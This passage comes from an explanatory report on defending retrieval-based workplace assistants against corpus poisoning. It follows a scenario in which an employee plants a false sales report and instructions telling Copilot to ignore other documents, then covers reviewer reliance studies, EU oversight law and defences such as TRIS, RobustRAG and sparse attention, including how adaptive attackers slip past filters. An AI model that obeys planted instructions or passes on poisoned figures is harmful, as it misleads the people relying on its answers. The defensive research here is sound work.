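| Shared a plain false report | both accounts, with authors and links | the two accounts conflict |
| Told Copilot to ignore other documents | her account, with a link | the author is a saleswoman, not the regional manager |
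| Also told it not to cite her report | her account, without a link | the citation is missing |
| Shared a plain false report, then deleted it | her figures under Alice's name | the link is dead |

RoyChowdhury and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that Bob would become suspicious if he saw both accounts, but they didn't test this. They also worried that an answer without links might look like the model's own knowledge and so seem more credible. Bob could refuse to use any answer without a citation, but Eve could then make Copilot useless to him on any subject she chose.

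To have a fair chance of catching Eve, a reviewer would need to see:

- every passage the system retrieved, including those the answer ignored
- any conflict between those passages, preferably side by side
- each document's author and date, who can edit it, and whether it still exists
- at least one record from outside the corpus for any figure that matters.

The retrieval software should produce the list of passages, because Eve's instructions can make the model omit documents. If the system had retrieved Alice's memo and the model had ignored it, this list would show Bob the conflict again. If the system had never retrieved the memo, only the outside record would help.

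### How often people open a citation

Links to sources are useful only if people follow them, and most people in the available studies didn't. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to use nine AI systems and judge whether the answers were accurate. The students hovered over and clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, but even there the rates were only about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.

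The study was small, and a student may read a reference without touching it. But the figure was similar in a larger study, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), where participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%. Checked answers tended to get lower trust ratings, which could mean that checking reduced trust or that people checked the answers they already doubted.

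Professional reviewers may not do much better. In a survey of 30 peer reviewers reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 76.7% said they don't check references thoroughly, and 80% said they had never suspected a fake reference in a submission. A peer reviewer's job is to look for faults, although checking references is only a small part of it.

People check answers more when they see a reason to. A survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that respondents thought it important to be able to evaluate answers to high-stakes questions, such as medical or legal ones. About 52% said that passing information on to others was a reason to check it. Even so, respondents didn't check consistently or systematically. Bob's first question about jacket sales probably wouldn't feel high-stakes to him, because the decision to close the region comes later.

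### What sources and contradictions change

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative experiment on wrong answers, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In August 2024, they gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented assistant called Theta answered every question. The participants didn't know that half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the sources but were asked not to search the internet.

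| What came with the answer | Agreed with a correct answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made participants agree more with Theta, an AI assistant, whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with correct answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Workplace assistants typically give both, and about three-quarters of participants who saw both still agreed with Theta when it was wrong.

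The differences between the rows are more reliable than the percentages. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so many participants would have been wrong without Theta.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, those who did open one gave the correct answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Some of this gap may arise because careful people are more likely both to open sources and to answer correctly.

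This result doesn't automatically apply to retrieval poisoning. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, so opening one gave participants a chance to discover Theta's mistake. But if Bob opens Eve's report, he finds the same figures Copilot gave him, which could make him more confident in a false answer.

The experiment also compared answers with and without sources. When a wrong answer had no explanation, participants were less confident without sources (4.92 out of 7, compared with 5.43 with them), yet they agreed with the answer more often. In written comments, 29 participants said they had rejected answers because they lacked sources. Some people in Bob's position would therefore treat a missing citation as a warning, but Bob shouldn't assume that he would.

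Visible contradictions helped participants more. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the contradictory explanations and 83.3% of the consistent ones. Kim and colleagues found these contradictions in the generated answers and didn't assign them at random, so part of the difference may come from the particular questions.

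RoyChowdhury and colleagues' assumption about Bob is plausible, because a disagreement between two reports with different authors and opposite conclusions is easier to notice than a contradiction that requires arithmetic. But it isn't safe to rely on, since seven in ten participants accepted an answer that contradicted itself. An assistant should therefore point out any conflict.

There is less evidence for warnings about uncertainty. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which some kinds of warning helped and others didn't, and Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2024 analysis that showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference. A warning based on the model's own confidence may not appear for a poisoned answer, because the model has retrieved a clear document that supports the false figure. A note that Eve isn't a usual source for regional revenue would be more relevant, but these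 experiments didn't test such warnings.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting kinds of error: errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Bob would make the first kind by closing Whoville on Copilot's advice, and the second by assuming that a document is safe because no scanner flagged it.

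Expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
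|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This experiment is a good comparison for Bob because it opened with a run of correct suggestions, and Bob may have had months of correct answers before Eve's report appears. However, the suggestions were simulated, and nearly a third of the later ones were wrong, far more than in a usable product. The radiologists could also see the evidence on the image, whereas Bob may see only Eve's version.

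The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work, or if they had a more favourable view of AI. A review tool that lets people approve an answer with one click but requires a written report to reject it could therefore make review worse.

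Other studies find the opposite problem, that people reject correct AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with members of the public. Participants made an identification, then saw AI advice and could change their answer. They switched to a wrong suggestion in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. In both samples, they rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

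The order probably explains some of the contrast with the radiologists, since people who have already answered have an answer to defend. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which asking people to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. But a reviewer who distrusts correct answers also costs the company money, so a test of reviewers needs to count both trust in wrong answers and distrust of correct ones.

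*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in doctors' daily work, in which a classifier could barely tell from doctors' notes whether a chatbot had helped them. This suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot's text, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a false statement in it.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether reviewers can detect false answers produced by a poisoned corpus. The closest is a small test in *SilentRetrieval* (2026), in which three volunteers with Wikipedia editing experience judged 150 planted passages. They thought 78% of the passages from the SilentRetrieval attack would pass an initial review, compared with 34% of PoisonedRAG's and 12% of those from an older attack. The volunteers judged passages rather than answers, and the test gives no false-positive rate because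 all the passages were planted. The paper treats the result as only suggestive, but it does indicate that poisoned passages can be written well enough to get past people who are looking for bad edits.

### Reviewer hours

Checking whether an answer is true takes much longer than reading it. If a company produces $N$ answers a day, reviews a share $s$ of them and spends $t$ minutes on each, it needs

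$$H=\frac{N\,s\,t}{60}$$

hours of review a day. Suppose 2,000 employees each ask five questions per working day, which makes 10,000 answers. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 1.08 minutes on a question when they ignored the sources and 2.11 minutes when they opened one. Assume that comparing an answer with an independent record takes 15 minutes.

| What the reviewer does | Minutes per answer | Hours a day for all answers | Hours a day for 1% of answers |
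|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the answer | 1.08 | 180 | 1.8 |
| Opens a source | 2.11 | 352 | 3.5 |
| Checks an independent record | 15 | 2,500 | 25 |

If a reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day, checking every answer against an independent record would take 417 full-time reviewers, or about one for every five employees. Checking 1% of answers would take about four reviewers. The times for reading and opening sources are probably too low for a company, because the experiment used short yes-or-no questions.

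A company that insists on reviewing every answer will be tempted to settle for a quick read, which a poisoned answer passes. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, says that people who review automated decisions often have many cases and a tight schedule (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Green*). It is less clear whether time pressure itself increases automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes the earlier evidence as mixed.

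### Reviewing the decision

The usual way to limit the volume of review is to check only answers with serious consequences. This makes the workload manageable, but somebody has to recognise those answers in advance. "How are the jackets selling?" sounds routine, and Bob might ask it weeks before anyone proposes closing a region. By then he may have copied Eve's figures into his own report, and nobody would remember that they came from Copilot.

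Attaching the review to the decision would be more reliable. Before the company closes a region, signs a large contract or changes a supplier's bank details, somebody would have to trace each important figure to a record outside the assistant. The rule would apply wherever the figures came from, so it would also catch honest mistakes. It wouldn't protect the many small decisions that people make on Copilot's advice without formal approval.

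### A record that Eve can't change

An independent source is one that the attacker couldn't have changed and that doesn't take its figures from the same document. Bob's own report isn't independent if he copied it from Copilot's answer, and neither is a second answer from Copilot. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and then repeat the tasks using follow-up prompts. Participants gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight, but the increases were not due to corrected mistakes.

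Older records can be useful because they existed before the attack. Alice and Eve both give fourth-quarter sales and the change from the third quarter, so Bob can calculate the third-quarter sales each report implies. Alice's $11.1 million in North Whoville, up 65%, implies third-quarter sales of $11.1 million ÷ 1.65, or about $6.7 million. Eve's $1.1 million, down 65%, implies $1.1 million ÷ 0.35, or about $3.1 million.

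| District | Third-quarter sales implied by Alice's memo | Implied by Eve's report |
|---|---|---|
| North Whoville | $6.7 million | $3.1 million |
| West Whoville | $11.3 million | $5.5 million |
| South Whoville | $18.7 million | $8.2 million |

Bob could check last quarter's accounts to see which column is right, even if Copilot had shown him only Eve's report. If Eve had started from the true third-quarter figures, her report would pass this check, and Bob would need the fourth-quarter ledger to catch her.

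No experiment on poisoned answers has measured how much independent sources help. The case for them is mainly logical, since only outside evidence can reveal a falsehood that the retrieved documents support. A 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues offers some indirect support. It found that people and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task than when they didn't. A person who fetches the ledger figure is doing a part that the assistant can't. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and it doesn't establish that dividing the work caused the improvement.

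### A second reviewer

A second reviewer helps only if they make different mistakes from the first. For example, if one reviewer missed a hypothetical 60% of false answers, a second who made the same mistakes would miss the same 60%.

| Second reviewer | False answers that both miss |
|---|---|
| Reads the same documents and makes the same mistakes | 60% |
| Reads the same documents but makes independent mistakes, also missing 60% | 36% |
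| Checks the ledger, makes independent mistakes and misses 5% | 3% |

Two reviewers who read only Eve's report would probably be close to the first row, because they would have the same false evidence. The second signature might even make things worse if each reviewer assumes the other has checked.

It is better to give the second reviewer the question without Copilot's answer or the first reviewer's verdict. She would look in the ledger for jacket sales in Whoville and write down the figure, and someone would then compare it with Copilot's answer. This approach is based on the finding that people rely less on AI when they decide before seeing its answer. It takes as long as doing the research without an assistant, so it makes sense only for large decisions.

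### Planted errors

If one answer in 10,000 is poisoned and reviewers check 100 a day, they will see a poisoned answer about once every 100 working days. If they find none for several months, that is almost no evidence of whether they would recognise one. A company can test this by adding false answers to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers approve.

The company should measure reviewers' miss rate and false-positive rate, as it would for a detector, which means also counting the correct answers they reject. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a narrower measure of automation bias, which counts how often people give up a correct judgement after seeing wrong output. To use it, the company has to record each reviewer's own answer before showing them the generated one.

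Tests of reviewers have to resemble the real threat, so each false answer has to cite a document that supports it, while an outside record contradicts it. This measures whether reviewers check facts, whereas a false answer with a broken citation only measures whether they click on links. The company should keep these documents in the test system to avoid poisoning its own corpus, and tell reviewers the result before anyone can act on the false answer.

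Small tests give only rough results. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the measured detection rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Two planted errors a week would give about 100 results in a year, enough to notice a serious decline. None of these studies tested whether planted errors keep reviewers alert, so the evidence better supports using them to measure detection than to improve it.

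### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Depending on the risk and the context, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

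- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it safely.

The provider can build the necessary oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. A separate article requires that organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires two people to verify a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and it allows exceptions for police and border control.

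These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets two dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

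An assistant that answers questions about jacket sales would normally fall outside these categories, so Article 14 wouldn't require anyone to check Bob's answer. A RAG system that helps select job applicants could well be covered, and someone could poison its source documents too.

Even where Article 14 applies, it requires less than the experiments suggest is necessary. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, but they can be aware of it and still miss errors, and the article sets no detection rate. It also doesn't explicitly require a source outside the system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 40 oversight policies and concluded that people can't perform the functions those policies require of them. His survey predates today's chatbots, and the bird identification results show that a knowledgeable person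 can improve on an AI system. But an organisation that wants more than formal compliance would have to give its overseers independent records and measure how many false answers they catch.

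## Whether the measures cover one another's failures or the design must change

A reviewer with independent records will still miss some false answers, just as filters, permission checks and audits miss some poisoned documents. But if a company uses all these measures, an attack has to get past every one.

On one view, the measures can cover one another's failures, so none of them has to be perfect. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) make this argument for filters in *TRIS*. A planted passage has to match the question, contain text that steers the model and make a claim the model will accept. Changing the passage to meet one requirement may make it harder to meet another, so several modest checks could together stop most attacks.

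The opposing view is that extra checks don't fix the underlying vulnerability. The system combines instructions and documents into one text, which RoyChowdhury and colleagues blame for Eve's success, and the model treats retrieved documents as reliable. An attacker therefore needs only one document that passes every check. Much of the disagreement is about whether the measures tend to fail on the same documents.

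### Three imperfect layers

Suppose a filter misses 20% of poisoned documents, a permission check misses 50% and a reviewer misses 50%. These rates are invented. If the three make their mistakes independently, the share that gets through is

$$0.2\times0.5\times0.5=0.05,$$

or 5%. But if the permission check and the reviewer also miss everything that the filter misses, 20% gets through and the two extra layers add nothing. In general, the share can't exceed the lowest of the three miss rates.

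The result can be closer to 20% than to 5% even without perfect overlap. Suppose 80 of 100 poisoned documents are crude and 20 are plausible, and errors are independent within each group.

| | 80 crude documents | 20 plausible documents | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter misses | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Permission check misses | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Reviewer misses | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| All three miss, on average | 0.6 | 13.0 | 13.6 |

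The overall miss rates are the same as before, but almost 14% of the documents now get through. An attacker who plants only plausible documents gets 65% of them through. A company therefore can't calculate its combined miss rate by multiplying the rates its vendors report. It has to run all its measures on the same documents and count how many get past every measure.

False alarms also add up. If each layer wrongly stops 5% of legitimate documents and the errors are independent, three layers stop about 14%.

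### Why Eve's report can pass every check

Several measures can fail at once on a document like Eve's plain report. It has no near-copies for a filter to group and no odd wording. *GuardRAG* (2026), which describes a filter that removes suspicious clusters of passages, acknowledges that the pattern may be too weak when the system retrieves only a few poisoned documents. The permission check accepts the report because Eve may share it with Bob. If Bob opens the citation, he finds the same figures the assistant gave him.

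These failures have common causes. Because Eve copied Alice's format, the report looks normal to both the filter and Bob. Her job gives her permission to share it and a believable reason to have written it. All three checks are based on the document or Eve's permissions, neither of which shows how many jackets the company sold.

A check against the finance department's ledger would fail for different reasons than a filter would, such as an error in the accounts, so adding this check should reduce the total more than adding another filter. Restricting who can write official figures would also stop Eve.

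### TRIS as a test of layers

TRIS, which a team at the University of Texas at Dallas published in September 2026, puts three filters between the retriever and the model.

1. The clustering layer turns the retrieved passages into embeddings with a second encoder, sorts them into three groups and keeps the largest.
2. The overlap layer compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage and discards the passage if they share too many words.
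3. The memory check asks a language model to answer the question without any passages, then drops passages that strongly contradict its answer. If the model is unsure, the passage stays.

By default, TRIS runs the memory check only when the other two layers disagree. Bin Munir and colleagues tested this version with GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 questions from each of three datasets. They planted five passages per question and retrieved 50.

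| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success without TRIS | 67% | 87% | 64% |
| Attack success with TRIS | 3% | 14% | 4% |
| Correct answers under attack, with TRIS | 74% | 58% | 76% |
| Correct answers with no attack and no defence | 76% | 74% | 82% |

This is strong protection, but the team's tests of each layer on Natural Questions show where it comes from. The tests used two attacks: passages that repeat the question, and passages whose wording the attacker optimised using the retriever's calculations.

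| Attack success rate | Repeated question | Optimised for the retriever |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67% | about 74% |
| Clustering | 33% | 57% |
| Overlap | 4% | about 71% |
| Memory check | 68% | about 71% |
| Clustering and overlap | 3% | 53% |
| Clustering and memory check | 11% | 28% |
| Overlap and memory check | 3% | 68% |
| All three | 9% | 28% |

The overlap layer provides nearly all the defence against the repeated question, and it detects the same cue that Kumar and Sahaym criticised in other evaluations. Clustering and the memory check work much better together against the optimised passages than either does alone, which is good evidence that layers can complement each other.

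Adding a layer can also make attacks more successful. With all three layers always on, attacks that repeated the question succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 3% for clustering and overlap alone. On HotpotQA, the rate rose from 12% to 31%. Bin Munir and colleagues explain that the memory check sometimes discards clean passages, which leaves the model with less true text to counter any remaining poison.

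#### An attacker who knows the architecture

Bin Munir and colleagues then tested an attacker who knows how TRIS works, but not its settings, and rephrases the question instead of repeating it. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.97 of the five planted passages still reached the top 50. The overlap layer removed almost nothing, and attacks succeeded on 32% of questions. Keeping the memory check always on cut the success rate to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%.

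The memory check weakened the defense against one attack and strengthened it against another, and a company doesn't know in advance which it will face. The check also adds 16 to 19 seconds per question to a system that otherwise takes about 0.35 seconds.

In a harsher test on 30 questions, the team put the planted passages at the top of the prompt. An attacker who rephrased the question and varied the false claims succeeded 50% of the time against clustering and overlap, and 33% of the time against all three layers.

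The layers are also less independent of the attack than their design suggests. The team used a second encoder for clustering so that an attacker who had tailored passages to the retriever would still face an unfamiliar encoder. Attack success on Natural Questions was 32% with the second encoder and 33% with the retriever's own, which the team reports as a negative result.

Bin Munir and colleagues did not test a stronger attacker who also knows the second encoder, or one who knows every threshold and which claims the model treats as true. They call this gap the most important limitation of their evaluation.

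#### What TRIS would do for Bob

TRIS would probably help Bob much less than the headline figures suggest. When the team planted a single passage among the 50, the attack never succeeded even without a defence, so the test doesn't show whether TRIS would stop a lone document that does work. With only five retrieved passages, attacks succeeded against TRIS 85% to 93% of the time, because clustering is unreliable on so few.

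The memory check can't help with private sales figures either. On ten questions about events after the model's training, it abstained every time. Abstaining is the right behaviour, since it removed none of the 50 clean passages, but it leaves only two working layers. Those two removed all 30 planted passages in that test, although the overlap layer would help little against Eve's report, which doesn't repeat Bob's question.

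One published failure closely resembles her report. The planted passage imitated a genuine Wikipedia article and changed only the name that answered the question. It didn't repeat the question, it fell in the same group as the clean passages, and the false name was plausible enough to pass the memory check. According to Bin Munir and colleagues, such imitations made up most of the attacks that still succeeded on HotpotQA.

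### Answering from each passage separately

Instead of adding filters, a designer can change how the model uses retrieved passages. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which never shows the model all the passages at once.

1. Split the retrieved passages into groups, which can be as small as one passage.
2. Ask the model the question once for each group, and have it say "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant.
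3. Extract the keywords from each answer, counting each keyword at most once per answer.
4. Keep the keywords whose count is at least $\mu=\min(\alpha n,\beta)$, where $n$ is the number of answers other than "I don't know" and the operator chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$.
5. Ask the model to answer the question from those keywords alone.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 3. If four passages lead to the answer "rose" and one to "fell", then $n=5$ and $\mu=2$, so only "rose" is kept. Eve's report can add only one to the count of any keyword, even if she writes an order to ignore other documents or anything else in it.

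This limit makes a guarantee possible. Suppose an attacker can add at most $k'$ passages. In a simple vote, the added passages can't change the winning answer if it leads the runner-up by more than $k'$ votes among the remaining clean passages. For keywords, Xiang and colleagues generate an answer from every set of keywords that the attacker could cause the system to keep, then take the worst answer.

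Without an attack, RobustRAG correctly answered 71% of the questions in RealtimeQA, a set about recent news, and ordinary RAG answered 69%. RobustRAG could guarantee a correct answer on 38% of the questions, while ordinary RAG could guarantee none. The evaluation mostly assumed one malicious passage among ten. Unlike an adaptive test, the guarantee holds against attacks nobody has thought of yet, whether they use falsehoods or instructions.

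But useful passages have to outnumber malicious ones. Xiang and colleagues point out that otherwise even a person couldn't answer accurately from the passages alone. If Alice's memo and Eve's report are the only relevant documents, $n=2$ and $\mu=0.8$, so both "rose" and "fell" are kept. The model then has to choose between the two keywords without knowing whose document each came from.

#### Later retests of RobustRAG

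Other groups have since confirmed that RobustRAG stops many attacks, but its effect on accuracy on clean questions varies by model. Quan and colleagues found that it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 38% to 6% with Llama-3.1-8B. In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured attack success rates of 9% to 24% with RobustRAG on Mistral-7B, compared with 18% to 48% without a defence. On clean questions, RobustRAG raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points but lowered Vicuna-7B's by 11 to 19 points. Each answer took 26 to 27 seconds.

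Questions that need facts from several passages are especially hard, because a model given one passage at a time can't combine them. Putting more passages in each group helps, but one malicious passage then spoils the whole group. Bin Munir and colleagues measured RobustRAG's accuracy under attack on HotpotQA at only 5% with one setting and 67% with another. They couldn't reconcile the 5% with a smaller rerun of the same setting, and they had simplified the keyword step, so neither number is a fair estimate of RobustRAG's usual accuracy.

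RobustRAG's need for a majority of clean passages is a firmer limit. When Dahal and Xiong planted five passages per question and retrieved five, their adapted version of RobustRAG endorsed the false claim in 71% of the HotpotQA answers with a clear verdict, compared with 38% when they planted one.

Newer designs reduce the cost but keep a similar condition. PRA-RAG looks at combinations of $n$ passages out of $K$ and chooses one that lies close to most of the others. Its guarantee requires more than half of the combinations to be free of poison:

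$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n}>\frac12\binom{K}{n},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the number of poisoned passages. In the main tests, $K=8$ and $n=3$, which gives 56 combinations. One poisoned passage leaves 35 clean combinations, but two leave only 20, so the guarantee covers just one poisoned passage in eight.

*ReliabilityRAG* describes a method for web search that prioritizes more reliable documents and keeps some guarantees when the number of malicious ones is limited. This could help Bob if the system ranked Alice's memo above Eve's report. The company would have to supply that ranking, for example by basing it on its write permissions.

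### Sparse attention between documents

RobustRAG needs many calls to the model. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, keep a single call but change what the model can attend to while it reads. Normally, each token can draw on every earlier token, so a false report can affect how the model represents the true memo that follows it. Their method, SDAG, blocks this with a table of permissions:

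$$A_{r,c}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\le r \text{ and } r,c \text{ are in the same document},\\ 1 & \text{if } c\le r \text{ and } c \text{ is in the instructions or } r \text{ is in the question or answer},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A token at position $r$ can attend to one at position $c$ only if $A_{r,c}$ is 1. The model therefore reads each document separately, then uses all of them to write its answer.

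Dekel and colleagues tested SDAG on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, including TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They put the planted documents directly among the retrieved ones. These are the results for Llama-8B:

| Attack success, ordinary attention → SDAG | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planted document of five | 68% → 41% | 47% → 20% | 41% → 17% |
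| Two of five | 77% → 63% | 62% → 46% | 52% → 39% |
| Three of ten | 82% → 67% | 66% → 49% | 55% → 43% |

SDAG helps most against a single planted document, where filters that look for near-copies are weakest. But many of the answers it changed were still wrong. With one planted document on Natural Questions, attack success fell by 24 percentage points while accuracy rose by only 4. The attack also worked better when the planted document was similar to the clean ones, which would help Eve, whose document copies Alice's format.

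Combining SDAG with RAGDefender gives the best evidence here that layers can fail independently. When three of the ten documents were planted, multiplying the two defences' separate effects predicts attack success rates of 31%, 19% and 16% on the three datasets. Dekel and colleagues measured 26%, 18% and 14%. RAGDefender looks for planted documents that resemble one another, while SDAG limits how much each document affects the rest, so it makes sense that they fail on different questions.

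SDAG lowers accuracy when there is no attack, although a short round of extra training recovered the loss. It also requires control over the model's attention, which customers of a hosted model don't have. It can't neutralise a document that is persuasive by itself. In Dahal and Xiong's tests with five planted passages on Natural Questions, at least one of the passages was enough by itself to reproduce the attacker's answer in 91 of 92 successful attacks.

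### Separating instructions from data

Neither RobustRAG nor SDAG specifies which text the model may follow as instructions. A design that did would treat everything in a retrieved document only as information, so Eve's sentence telling Copilot to prefer her report would have no more influence than any other sentence in it.

Perfect separation would block leaks that depend on an instruction in an email, and would leave Eve with only her plain report, which had failed on Copilot. RoyChowdhury and colleagues worried about cases where a user wants the assistant to follow the steps in a document, but the system could ask the user first.

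Separating instructions from data wouldn't stop a false claim such as Eve's sales figure, because the figure is data the model is supposed to use. If the system retrieves only Eve's report, Bob will still get the answer that sales fell, even if the model follows no instructions in documents.

An attacker can also turn some instructions into claims. For example, the statement "Alice's memo used preliminary figures and is out of date" may have the same effect as the order "Ignore Alice's memo." CorruptRAG similarly presents the correct answer as outdated and a false one as the latest.

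The case for changing the design is therefore strongest for malicious instructions, because separating instructions from data would remove the cause, while detection has to recognise each new wording. Changing how the model reads cannot supply a fact that the corpus lacks, so against falsehoods a company gains more from controlling who can write official figures and checking important ones against a separate record.

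### The measures against four cases

The table applies the measures to an outsider's instruction (such as a malicious email), an outsider's falsehood (such as an edited web page), an insider's falsehood (such as Eve's plain report) and a leak of secrets (such as EchoLeak). The entries are judgements, not measured rates, and assume that the company has set up each measure correctly.

| Measure | Outsider's instruction | Outsider's falsehood | Insider's falsehood | Leak of secrets |
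|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters that compare passages | Sometimes help | Help if enough clean passages agree | Weak against a single good report | Little help |
| Scanners for instructions | Catch many, miss new wordings | No help | No help | Help if they recognise the instruction |
| Read permissions | Little help | Little help | No help if the author shares the document | Limit what can leak |
| Answers only from sources with restricted write access | Strong | Strong | Strong, unless a trusted author lies or loses a password | Strong if outside text stays out of the prompt |
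| Audits of important questions against a separate record | Can find it before it does harm | Can find it before it does harm | Can find it before it does harm | Little help |
| Review against a separate record | Catches false answers | Strong | Strong | Often too late |
| Separate answers, then aggregation | Strong if useful passages are in the majority | Strong if useful passages are in the majority | Weak if one memo holds the truth | Untested |
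| Sparse attention | Untested | Partial help | Partial help at best | Untested |
| Separation of instructions and data | Strong if the boundary holds | No help | No help | Strong against leaks that need an instruction |
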